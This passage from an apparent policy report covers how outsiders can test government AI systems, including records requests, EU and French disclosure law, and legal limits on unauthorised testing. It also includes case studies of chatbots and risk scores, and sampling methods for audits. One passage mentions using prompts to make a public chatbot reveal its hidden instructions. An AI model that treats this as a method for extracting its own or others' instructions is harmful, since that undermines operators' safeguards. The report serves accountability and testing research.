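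*CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for defending government chatbots, treats their conversation logs as federal records that agencies must keep for set periods. It suggests that people could request the logs of a chatbot's safety decisions, but that the law-enforcement exemption might let agencies withhold details of how its defences are set up.

Journalists at Cascade PBS and KNKX used requests under state law to obtain thousands of pages of Washington city officials' ChatGPT logs, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). About half of the sentences in one official letter matched the chatbot's output fully or in part.

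*GovChat*, a 2026 study, did this on a larger scale. It catalogued chatbot deployments at 53 federal agencies, all 50 states and 77 local governments, then used public-records requests to collect 3,216 chat threads from 2023 to 2026. The threads come from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. Officials used chatbots for policy analysis in 651 threads, contracting in 508 and public outreach in 319, as well as for routine work such as drafting emails. Nineteen percent of the legal citations the chatbots generated were wrong.

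Testers could use the catalogue as a second list for checking inventories, and the threads to decide which tasks to imitate. The 19 percent is an error rate under real working conditions, which adversarial tests seldom provide, but it covers only jurisdictions that released logs. None of the threads come from a federal agency. No one was trying to make these chatbots fail, so the logs may be of little use in predicting how the chatbots would respond to a determined attacker.

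### France's right to an algorithm's rules

France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 gives people a more specific right. An authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so and, if the person asks, explain the algorithm's rules and main features. The Act also confirms that source code can be an administrative document, which anyone may request unless releasing it would reveal a protected secret. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, call the law arguably the international "gold standard".

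In practice, the right of access has worked badly. Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes*, report that researchers asked about 14 algorithms in 2023, from metro turnstiles to a model that estimates the risk of tax fraud. They received six substantive replies, five of which were refusals. The sixth came from the public employment service, Pôle Emploi, which released the code it used to prioritise emails from jobseekers. Some of the 14 algorithms belonged to private companies and the requests used several laws, so the results are an imperfect measure of how authorities treat the 2016 Act. The courts have hardly tested the right to source code either. Ducros and colleagues found only two relevant judgments from June 2022 to August 2024.

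One reason may be that an authority can refuse by not replying. Under the French government's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), a month of silence counts as a refusal of a request for an algorithm's rules. The person then has to decide whether to challenge the refusal without an explanation for it.

The case of France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, shows how long disclosure can take. Every month its risk score analyses the data of more than 32 million people to select claimants for checks, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net. The group and 14 other organisations challenged the score before France's highest administrative court in October 2024. CNAF had refused to disclose the code of the version in use. It published the code of its new model on 15 January 2026, but five days later it was still defending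 secrecy in the case, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) complained in a court filing.

Cnaf presents publishing the code as part of an ethical approach to designing the model. Outsiders can now study the code of a benefit-risk score while it is in use, but they still need realistic claimant data to find out whom the score disadvantages.

### The EU's power to request a test

*Article 77* of the EU AI Act lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as those that handle discrimination complaints, obtain documents that the Act requires and request technical testing of high-risk systems. Each member state must publish a list of these bodies. A body can request testing if the documents do not settle whether someone has broken the law. The market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, must then organise the testing within a reasonable time and involve the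 body closely. US audit statutes and the French Act have no clear equivalent.

The European Union amended this article in 2026. Bodies could previously request the documents directly and only had to inform the regulator. Now they must go through the regulator, which must obtain the documents from the supplier or user where necessary, "without undue delay". The bodies keep any direct powers that other laws give them. The change could help a small equality body that a large supplier would have ignored, but it also makes the body depend on how quickly the regulator works.

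The dates limit what anyone can get for now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 77 |
| 2 December 2027 | The main duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as policing and access to benefits |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The power to request documents therefore took effect well before most of those documents had to exist. A benefit-scoring system that an authority started using in 2026 may need no technical file under the Act until 2030, unless its design changes significantly. The Commission had proposed dropping the duty to register a conclusion that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, but the amendments kept it in simplified form.

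Universities, journalists and campaign groups cannot use Article 77 themselves. They can complain to a body that can use it, but that body must keep the information it obtains confidential, so a complainant may learn that a system broke the law without seeing the evidence.

### Testing without permission

An outsider who asks a public chatbot ordinary questions runs little legal risk, but the risk grows if she tries to get around its controls. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the second offence covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not those who misuse information they were entitled to see. It is less clear how this narrow reading applies to someone who uses prompts to make a chatbot reveal its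 hidden instructions, since she stays on a page that the agency opened to everyone.

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who look for security flaws in a system, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make systems of that kind safer. Because it only guides federal prosecutors, a state can still prosecute and a supplier can still sue. It may also not cover testing a fraud score for unfair treatment of foreigners, because a score can be unfair without having a security flaw.

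Copyright law raises the same difficulty because it restricts breaking digital locks on software. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that US exemptions allow some research on protected systems. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to add an exemption for research into bias and other harmful outputs of AI.

Knowingly giving a federal agency materially false information is also a crime, separate from hacking, and the 2022 policy does not cover it. A researcher who filed pairs of invented benefit claims to see which ones the software flagged could break that law even if she used the agency's public form as intended. She would also take staff time away from real claims. A realistic paired test of an eligibility or fraud system therefore needs a separate copy of the software or the agency's agreement.

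Federal agencies invite some testing. A 2020 directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency requires civilian agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies. Each policy must say which internet-accessible systems researchers may test and how to report what they find, and must promise that the agency won't pursue legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith. A prompt that made a public chatbot reveal another person's claim would clearly expose a vulnerability. The directive is about security, so it would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that gave worse advice to people who wrote in Spanish. An agency could extend its own policy to such faults, but the directive does not require it to.

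Researchers have asked for a *safe harbour*, a promise of protection for testing that follows set rules. A 2024 open letter signed by several hundred people asked AI companies for a legal safe harbour, which would rule out lawsuits, and a technical one, which would stop companies from suspending researchers' accounts. For government systems, OMB or Congress could extend the existing disclosure policies to cover harmful and biased outputs.

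The law could reduce the risk of attackers claiming to be researchers by requiring testers to register, stop as soon as they reach personal data, and report faults promptly. Deciding when testers may publish is harder. Details of a weakness in a fraud score could help people cheat, but an agency that could delay publication indefinitely could hide an embarrassing result. A fixed period, after which the tester may publish unless a court extends it, seems a fair compromise.

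An agency also cannot waive its supplier's right to sue, so the supplier would have to agree to the safe harbour in the contract. A safe harbour protects testers from punishment but does not give them access to systems, so it would mostly help people who test chatbots and other systems that the public can already reach.

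## Outside tests so far and how each system was chosen

Outsiders have published tests of only a few government AI systems. Some chose from a list, some tried a chatbot that anyone could open, and some obtained a system through a records request or from the agency itself. The route largely determined how much access they had, and so whether they could try to make the system fail or only check how the agency managed it.

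### Choosing from a list in the Netherlands

For *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit had to compile a list of systems before it could choose any. It asked every ministry to name its most important algorithms that predict something or recommend an action, and that substantially affect government behaviour or decisions about people and businesses. Virtually no ministry had a central overview of its algorithms. The answers covered 86 algorithms, 29 of which took decisions automatically. The auditors considered the list adequate but not comprehensive. Ministries had no shared definition of an algorithm and interpreted the request differently, so a system that officials did not think of as an algorithm, or as important, could not be selected.

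From these answers the auditors picked three:

- a decision tree that recommends which applications from the public need extra checks
- a system that detects unusual objects and alerts inspectors
- face recognition that controls entry to a site or building.

All three systems were in daily use, substantially affected people or businesses, and used different techniques. The auditors wanted variety because they were trying out a new audit framework. The framework's questions cover responsibility for the algorithm, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls such as passwords and access rights. Ethics is part of all four areas.

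The auditors relied on documents and what officials told them. Two of the three owners could not prove that they controlled the IT risks, in part because outside companies ran the algorithms and officials assumed that those companies had proper safeguards. One agency had designed its algorithm to flag a problem with an application without giving the reason, so that staff would do their own checks. That is sensible, but an audit of documents cannot show whether it works. An adversarial tester could add some wrongly flagged applications to the queue and count how many the staff cleared.

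A year later the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) applied the framework to nine algorithms at nine organisations. It started from its earlier analysis, added newer information, and chose among algorithms in current use by their impact on people and businesses, risk of irresponsible use, sector and type. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
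|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Met the requirements |
| Driver-testing office | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met the requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are regular | Met the requirements |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | No agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |
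| National Office for Identity Data | Judges the quality of passport photographs | The same, and it could not verify the results itself |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide on pandemic aid for businesses | Weak IT controls |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Helps award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

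The auditors mostly checked controls. They found, for example, that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff could access the algorithm and its data, which a tester who only fed in invented cases would not have discovered. But the audit left open some questions that an adversarial test could have answered. The auditors established that the police did not check their forecasts for bias and that the identity office could not verify its photo checks, but not that either algorithm was biased. If the identity office had let a team test its software with passport photographs of people with different skin tones, the team could have partly answered that question for the photo checks in an afternoon. Similarly, the algorithm that judges fitness to drive passed because the office responsible managed it properly, which is weaker evidence that its medical judgements are right than passing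 a direct test of them would be.

Because the auditors went looking for risk, two thirds is also not an estimate of how many Dutch government algorithms would fail.

The state secretary for digitalisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The police and the migration service were less receptive, and the Netherlands Court of Audit called their response particularly worrying. The court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

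### How GAO picked 12 agencies

GAO, the US federal auditor, chose agencies instead of systems for *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). It selected 12 that had publicly reported using generative AI in 2023 or 2024. It read the AI inventories of 11 (Defense does not have to file one), looked for duplicate and missing entries, and asked the agencies to confirm which uses involved generative AI. It also collected officials' views on the difficulties and interviewed White House staff.

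Between 2023 and 2024, generative AI uses at the 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282, while all AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110. For 84 of the 282, agencies had done no more than identify a need, and they were still acquiring or developing another 75, so 56 percent of the generative AI uses were probably not ready to test.

GAO's review described what agencies were doing and did not test any of the 282. The selection was reasonable for that purpose, but it would have had a weakness as a way of finding systems to attack, because an agency that used generative AI without disclosing it could not have been selected.

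### New York's MyCity chatbot

The Markup and THE CITY, two nonprofit newsrooms, tested New York City's MyCity chatbot in 2024. They didn't need an inventory to find it, because the city had announced it in October 2023 as the first citywide AI chatbot, which would give business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 web pages (City of New York, 2023). It was an attractive target because the city had promoted it heavily and a business owner who believed a wrong answer could end up breaking the law.

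The reporters had the same access as anyone else. They asked questions a small business owner might ask about housing, employment and consumer rules, and compared the answers with the law. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the chatbot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances. The original March 2024 report, reposted as The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), described the chatbot's information as often incomplete and at worst "dangerously inaccurate".

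This was a mild form of adversarial testing. The reporters looked for errors on subjects where mistakes would cause harm, but they asked ordinary questions and did not try to trick the chatbot. They published examples of wrong answers but no error rate. The examples were enough to show that the chatbot was unsafe to rely on.

Readers then tested the chatbot too. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if a landlord does not make repairs, and got an unqualified no. The Markup asked the same question twice, word for word, and received two very different answers, one with a disclaimer that the chatbot was not a lawyer. The city may have been changing the system while people were testing it. The city also added a notice telling visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked whether the chatbot could be used for professional business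 advice, the chatbot answered yes.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. In March 2025 the city extended it from business questions to government services in general.

The city's auditors tested the chatbot as part of an audit of the whole MyCity programme, on which the city had spent more than $100 million. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's* (2025) MyCity system describes tests they ran to see whether the old problems remained. The chatbot refused to answer a question about business rubbish collection the first time, but gave a detailed answer the second. It gave nothing useful in response to "Any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but did when the words were in a more usual order. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" changed the result. The auditors noted that this sensitivity could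 disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

Unlike the reporters, the auditors could also ask for the agency's own data. Users had asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 of them had rated an answer. Fifty of the ratings were negative. The auditors reported this as 71 percent dissatisfaction, while the technology office put negative feedback at about 2.25 percent of all responses. Both figures seem to come from much the same complaints:

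- 50 ÷ 70 = 71 percent of those who gave a rating
- 50 ÷ 2,200 = 2.3 percent of all questions

Neither figure is an error rate. People who get a bad answer may be more likely to click a button, which would raise the first figure. The second counts everyone who said nothing as satisfied, including anyone who believed a wrong answer.

The two sides also disagreed about accuracy, which the office claimed was above 95 percent. The auditors said the office had divided by the wrong count of prompts, and that dividing by the number of questions asked gave between 84.8 and 92.7 percent for August 2025. The office's weekly report for that month recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors had found them easily.

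They recommended that the office red-team the chatbot. The office rejected all seven of their recommendations. It said it already red-teamed the chatbot, and as evidence it supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary did not show whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team had seen the newsrooms' coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first report. The test evidently mattered, but the city acted on it only once it had a new administration and a $12 billion budget gap.

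### Cal Fire's chatbot

In May 2025, the California governor's office promoted another chatbot, which the state fire agency, Cal Fire, offered for wildfire information. CalMatters tested it the following month. The stakes were clear because a resident might consult it with a fire approaching. The reporters again used only the public page, according to The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot*, a republication of the CalMatters report.

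They asked the same question in different words. "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" got a list of items from the chatbot. Three other versions, which used "go bag", "wildfire ready kit" and "fire preparedness kit", got only a link or a reply that it was unsure. Two of those terms appeared on the website it drew its answers from.

The reporters also checked answers against current facts. The chatbot used a six-day-old update and listed the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County as 50 percent contained when it was 85 percent contained. It found no job openings at Cal Fire when the state's job site had two. It could not provide information about evacuation orders.

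CalMatters concluded that the chatbot had given no incorrect answers, only outdated or unhelpful ones. That seems generous, because although the containment answer included its date, someone looking for work would have taken "no openings" as currently true. The outdated fire figure made the danger look worse than it was, but during a growing fire the same fault could make the danger look less serious than it is.

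Cal Fire had tested the chatbot too. Its deputy communications chief, Issac Sanchez, and a team of about four had submitted the questions they expected the public to ask. The team may have missed the problem with "go bag" because people who know the agency's vocabulary tend to use it. Cal Fire said it was improving the answers by reviewing what users typed, and one reply that had failed in early May worked by mid-June. The supplier, Citibot, sells chatbots to local governments across the United States, so a tester could try the same rewordings elsewhere.

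### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, tried to obtain a fraud-scoring system by sending freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe. It asked for the code, trained model and training data of systems that score people for risk. It contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam supplied a model that the reporters could run.

The city had used the model since 2017 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some investigations involved home visits. By the time the reporters received the model in autumn 2022, the city had suspended it because it had found bias that it could not remove.

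Rotterdam first released the code that trained the model and a list of its 315 inputs. After months of negotiation, it also released the trained model. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters found that the file containing the charts also held the underlying records, without names or postcodes. They took legal advice and decided to use the data and delete it after publication.

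With the model and the records, they could run a controlled experiment. They made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Any difference in the scores had to come from gender, because nothing else had changed. Like the city, they counted a person as flagged if the score was in the range of the top tenth. They repeated this for the other inputs, then for combinations suggested by interviews with people the city had investigated.

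| Comparison | How much likelier the first group was to be flagged |
|---|---|
| Women and men, all else equal | 1.25 times |
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Mothers in financial difficulty and men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

In the original records, women's average score was about 0.01 higher than men's. When the reporters changed only gender, the gap grew to almost 0.02. Women in the data had other characteristics that lowered their scores, which hid part of the effect of gender.

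The training data also helped explain the model's behavior. Age affected the score more than anything else, with younger people scoring higher, but the model had learned this pattern from data that included only 52 people under 27. A representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880.

Lighthouse Reports did not have the outcomes of past investigations, so it could not tell whether the model wrongly accused women more often than men. A higher score for a group is not in itself an error if the group breaks the rules more often. The records were also unrepresentative because about half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent in a random sample of the city's recipients. This made the threshold for a high score too strict. With an estimate of the real threshold, the model would have flagged nearly 50 percent of people with the migrant mother's characteristics,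 instead of 26 percent. Some of the altered records described people who hardly exist, such as someone over 60 with a small child.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It declined to share details of the model it was developing as a replacement.

That refusal shows the main problem with selection by disclosure. A city that has suspended a model probably risks less by releasing it than one that still depends on it every day. The dozens of cities that refused or did not supply a usable model may have had better or worse ones. Nobody outside those cities can tell, and the reporters' careful work on one model does not show how the others perform.

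### The Dutch probation service's risk algorithms

An inspectorate with legal powers can examine an agency that has not volunteered. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) began looking into algorithms in 2025 and took the probation service as its first case. According to its report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a preliminary study had pointed to risks there. One concern dated from 2020, when the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the algorithm OXREC could lead to ethnic profiling. OXREC predicts whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime, and probation officers must use it whenever they advise prosecutors or judges.

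The inspectors asked the service which algorithms it used, and it named seven. They chose the four that predict reoffending, because officers have to take the results into account and the results end up in court. They left out two that match people with work placements or care providers and one that screens for mild intellectual disability. None of the four chosen was in the Dutch Algorithm Register at the time, so a tester who started from the register would have missed them.

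The inspectors read the source code, its version history and the design documents, and interviewed staff. They found that the OXREC software had been wrong since the service introduced it in 2018:

- It used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the other way round.
- It treated people who had been in prison for less than six months as non-prisoners.
- It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 in predicting general reoffending, when the published figure was 0.571.

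The service had also left out two of the inputs, which made the scores of people with serious mental illness too low.

The fault in OXREC was that its software differed from its published formula. A tester could not have found this from the formula alone and needed the code or a good number of real scores.

To measure how far the scores were off, the inspectors generated every possible combination of OXREC's inputs, more than 2.9 million, and scored each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did. For general reoffending, the software's score was too low in 75 percent of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it was too high, the average error was 6.2 points. In about 21 percent of combinations, the error changed the risk category, usually to a lower one.

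An exhaustive search like this was possible because OXREC is a small model with 13 inputs. The Rotterdam model has 315 inputs, which would give 2^315 combinations, or roughly 10^95, even if each input had only two possible values. Testers of larger models have to choose which cases to try.

The share of real people in the wrong category could be higher or lower than 21 percent. The inspectors appear to have counted every combination once, so one that describes nobody counts as much as one that describes thousands of suspects. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), nevertheless referred to "approximately a quarter" of recommendations. Finding the true share would require recalculating the scores of actual cases, of which there are about 44,000 a year.

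The inspectors found no errors in the software of the other three algorithms, which predict reoffending by male sex offenders. They criticised the service because it had not carried out the required privacy assessments and because nobody had checked two of the three on a Dutch population. They also looked at how much officers relied on the results, and found that officers' final judgements matched the algorithms' in about 80 percent of cases. This might mean that officers copied the score, or that both drew on the same facts. An internal podcast had told officers that without OXREC their own judgement was no better than tossing a coin. The inspectorate did not examine how the errors had affected advice or sentences.

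It warned the service's directors in July 2025, before publishing, and they began correcting the software. The Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2025), the justice ministry's department for punishment and protection, reported in a December letter that the service was pausing OXREC. The service's director, Jessica Westerik, could not rule out that the errors had caused some people to be released too early or given longer sentences, but she thought it very unlikely, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

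The dispute over discrimination is unresolved. OXREC uses a person's income and a score for their neighbourhood. The inspectorate considers using either one forbidden unless the service takes extra measures, which it had not taken. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the government said that such distinctions can be justified under strict conditions, and that the service was investigating whether parts of OXREC discriminate.

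### Systems that the agency puts forward

The US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office chose what to test itself. Outsiders could not have picked the department's medical chatbots from a list, because it files no public AI inventory. The office selected two possible uses of language models in military medicine, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit behind the October 2024 conference exercise, ran the crowdsourced red-teaming, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three language models. In January 2025 the department announced that the participants had recorded over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

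Few outsiders could have assembled so many testers who would recognise a dangerous medical answer. The timing was also good, because the department was still considering these uses and could easily change or drop them. But the count of 800 findings does not give an error rate, and clinicians who worried about another system already running in their hospital could not add it to the exercise.

### Testing a stand-in

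Testers who cannot get access to an agency's system can test a similar one. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, tested general-purpose language models with 22,000 prompts about public services, without needing any agency's approval. GAO took the same approach when it covertly tested commercial chatbots.

Testing commercial chatbots is worthwhile in itself because many people will ask one about a benefit or a tax deadline without ever visiting a government website. It also lets testers ask far more questions than the reporters in New York or California did, so they can compare models and subjects instead of collecting examples.

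The results transfer less well to a government's own chatbot. MyCity ran on Microsoft's AI service, but its answers to business owners also depended on the city's web pages, its instructions to the model and the limits it later put on questions. A general model might give New York's minimum wage correctly when the city's chatbot got it wrong, or make up a rule that the city's chatbot would have looked up correctly. A tester could measure the difference by putting the same few hundred prompts to both. For a fraud score like Rotterdam's, testers have no comparable product to try, because each authority trains its model on its own records.

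### A standing office in New York City

Unlike these one-off tests, New York City's GUARD Act provides for a permanent city office to assess the AI tools that agencies use. Reporters found MyCity because the mayor had advertised it, and the auditors reached it through an expensive programme. Either route would probably miss a small scoring tool inside a benefits office. A permanent office could work through agencies' tools in order of risk and return to each one when it changes.

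Much depends on whether the new office can require agencies to give it access and respond to its recommendations. The technology office gave the city's auditors one page about its red-teaming and rejected all their recommendations, and the new office could expect similar treatment if it had no power to compel agencies. It would also be part of the city government whose tools it assesses, so its independence would depend on who appoints its head and who controls its budget.

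Political support is uncertain. In July 2026, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* reported that the mayor avoids using AI himself and faces calls both to expand the city's use of it and to restrain it. It is unclear whether the office had assessed any tools by early December 2026.

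## Drawing a sample and what its results can show

Reporters in New York, auditors in The Hague and the inspectors of the Dutch probation service all used their own judgement to choose which systems to test. They found faults, but their results can't show how common such faults are across a government. To estimate that, a tester has to draw a probability sample and account for any systems the sample could not have included.

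### What a few chosen tests can establish

A recent covert test by GAO, the US federal auditor, illustrates the difference, though it didn't involve AI. GAO invented 20 people and applied in their names for subsidised cover on the federal health insurance marketplace. By September 2025, 18 of the 20 had cover for that year, according to Roll Call's *ACA marketplace allowed fake enrollees, possible fraud, GAO says* (2025). A single approval would have proved that an invented person could get through. The test also located a weak point, because the four applicants GAO had entered for 2024 failed an identity check at first and then got approval by sending in false documents.

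GAO warned that its results "cannot be generalized to the enrollee population". It had made up its applicants instead of drawing them from real enrollees, so the 90 percent success rate of its fake applicants can't be used to estimate how many enrollees are fake. Similarly, an adversarial test of a deliberately chosen AI system can show that the system has weaknesses, but not how common those weaknesses are across government systems.

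A tester who can run only five tests should usually pick the five uses that could do the most damage, even though the results won't let her estimate the failure rate across all uses. Of the 3,611 federal use cases for 2025, 445 are labeled high-impact. If she drew five at random from the whole list, she would have a 52 percent chance of getting no high-impact use. Even if all five passed, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent. That estimate would be nearly useless, so she loses very little by giving it up, and testing the riskiest uses may get a dangerous fault fixed.

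Testing one system can also show what to check for in others that use the same product. Government Executive counted 102 federal use cases that run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot. A fault found in Copilot itself would be worth checking for in all of them, though each agency's settings and data could remove the fault or make it worse.

She can't turn the five results into a failure rate for government AI as a whole. If four of her systems fail, she can report that four of the five riskiest systems she could find failed, but not that 80 percent of government AI would fail.

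### Preparing the list

A tester with 40 slots can do more, but she has to prepare the list before drawing from it. If she wants to know about AI that agencies use now, she should exclude retired and planned uses. She also has to decide whether to include pilots, and write the decision down before she sees any results.

The stage field is sometimes wrong, as it was for ICE's translation tool. As a precaution that takes little work, she can pick about 20 of the "planned" entries at random and ask the agencies whether anyone is using them. If three of the 20 are in use, she should put the planned entries back in the pool she samples from.

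Lists also go out of date between publication and testing. Government Executive found Anthropic's Claude in 25 entries and reported that the administration had since ordered agencies to stop using the company's software, so some of those entries may describe uses that have ended. A tester who draws an entry for a discontinued use should record it as out of scope, not as a pass.

Finally, she needs to decide whether she is counting uses or products. A draw of use cases could pick Copilot several times, at different agencies. That is correct if she wants the share of uses that fail, but she would then be testing fewer products than uses.

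### Fixing the chances and weighting the results

Next she divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws separately from each. She gives high-impact uses a better chance of being drawn than the rest because their failures matter most. This is fair as long as she corrects for the unequal chances afterwards.

The correction, named after the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, gives each failure a weight of one divided by that system's chance of selection:

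estimated number of faulty systems = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over the failures found

If a faulty system has a 1 in 15 chance of selection, it is drawn on average once in 15 draws and counts as 15 faulty systems when it is, so it adds an average of one to the total. The same is true of every other faulty system on the list, whatever its chance of selection, as long as that chance is not zero. The estimate of how many systems are faulty is therefore right on average.

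The following example uses the 2025 federal counts and treats every entry as if it were deployed. The test results are invented.

| | High-impact | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases on the list | 445 | 3,166 | 3,611 |
| Drawn and tested | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Chance of selection | 6.7% | 0.32% | |
| Weight of each failure | 14.8 | 316.6 | |
| Failures found | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Estimated faulty uses | 178 | 317 | 495 |

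The raw failure rate is 13 ÷ 40, or 32.5 percent. This greatly overstates the rate for the whole list, because three quarters of the tests went to a group that makes up an eighth of its systems. The weighted rate is 495 ÷ 3,611, or about 13.7 percent.

That figure is unbiased, but it depends heavily on one test result. The single failure among the other uses accounts for 317 of the estimated 495 faulty uses, or 64 percent. Had that system passed, the estimate would have been 4.9 percent, and had one more in its group failed, 22.5 percent. The standard error is about 8.8 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the group with ten tests. The usual 95 percent range, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, would start below zero, a sign that the approximation doesn't work with so few failures.

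Reporting the groups separately, with exact ranges, is more honest. Twelve failures in 30 high-impact uses give a rate of 40 percent, with a 95 percent range of 23 to 59 percent. One failure in ten other uses gives a rate of 10 percent, with a range of 0.3 to 45 percent. The tester has therefore learned something useful about high-impact uses but very little about the others.

If she cared only about the overall rate, she should have tested about 7 high-impact uses and 33 others. With the same underlying failure rates, the standard error would then fall from about nine percentage points to about five. But she would learn little from seven tests about the systems that can do the most harm. No division of 40 tests serves both purposes well, so she has to decide which matters more.

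She may also want to divide the high-impact group by department, since nearly half of it belongs to Veterans Affairs. Drawing 10 of that department's 215 uses and 20 of the other 230 would spread the tests more widely. Each failure would then have a weight of 21.5 at Veterans Affairs and 11.5 elsewhere.

### How a downgrade changes the odds

In this design, the agency's own label determines how likely a system is to be tested. A system labeled high-impact has a 30 in 445 chance. If the agency removes that label, the chance drops to 10 in 3,166, about 21 times smaller. An official could therefore make an outside test of a tool much less likely by relabeling it, without hiding it.

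The weighted estimate stays unbiased when a system is wrongly labelled, because the system still has a known chance of selection and counts for more if the tester draws it. But she probably won't draw it, so the fault stays in place. If she does, that one failure adds 317 faulty uses to the estimate. Wrong labels therefore make serious faults harder to find and the estimate less stable.

The tester can avoid this for the 110 uses marked "presumed high-impact but determined not". In the design above, they are among the 3,166 others, and there is a 70 percent chance that she draws none of them. If she puts them in a separate group and draws eight, each has a 7.3 percent chance of being drawn, slightly higher than that of an admitted high-impact use. Downgrading a use then no longer protects it from testing. She can also check the label directly. If the downgraded uses do as much harm when they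 fail as the high-impact ones, the agencies' reasoning was probably wrong.

This only works for uses whose agencies admitted that the presumption applied. If an agency marks a tool "not high-impact", the tool stays in the large group. The tester could search the entries for words such as "fraud", "biometric" or "eligibility" and move the matches into the group with the higher chance of being drawn. She has to do this before the draw, because regrouping systems after seeing results would make the weights wrong.

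### When nothing fails

Suppose all 30 high-impact uses pass. It would be tempting to call high-impact AI safe, but 30 passes are weaker evidence than they seem. If a share p of the uses is faulty, each test has a chance of about 1 − p of missing the faulty ones, and 30 tests miss them all with a chance of (1 − p)^30. The largest p that would still produce such a clean result at least 5 percent of the time is:

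p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5 percent

Roughly 40 of the 445 high-impact uses could be faulty, and a tester could still draw 30 good ones without unusual luck. When a sample turns up no faulty uses, three divided by the number of tests approximates the upper limit on the share that could plausibly be faulty.

| Tests, all passed | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
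| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The size of the list hardly affects how many tests are needed, unless the tester covers a large part of it. A city with 400 systems needs nearly as many tests as a government with 4,000 to support the same claim, which puts a heavy burden on small jurisdictions.

These limits hold only for systems chosen at random. If agencies volunteered thirty systems and all of them passed, the results would set no limit on the failure rate among the systems they held back.

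### Mixing chosen and random tests

A tester can use her own judgement and still draw a random sample. She can pick five systems because they look dangerous, remove them from the list, and draw the remaining 35 at random. The five had a 100 percent chance of selection, so each represents only itself and has a weight of 1. If all five were high-impact, 440 high-impact systems remain, and drawing 25 of those gives each failure among them a weight of 17.6.

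Random tests can also improve later choices, because they reveal faults where nobody thought to look. Tax authorities face the same problem when they decide whom to audit, and they have far more data. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) studies how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could audit the taxpayers most likely to owe money while still estimating total unpaid tax. The IRS's risk model relies mainly on random audits. In the study's simulations, a model that learned only from random audits recovered between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less than one that also learned from targeted audits, and its results varied more from run to run.

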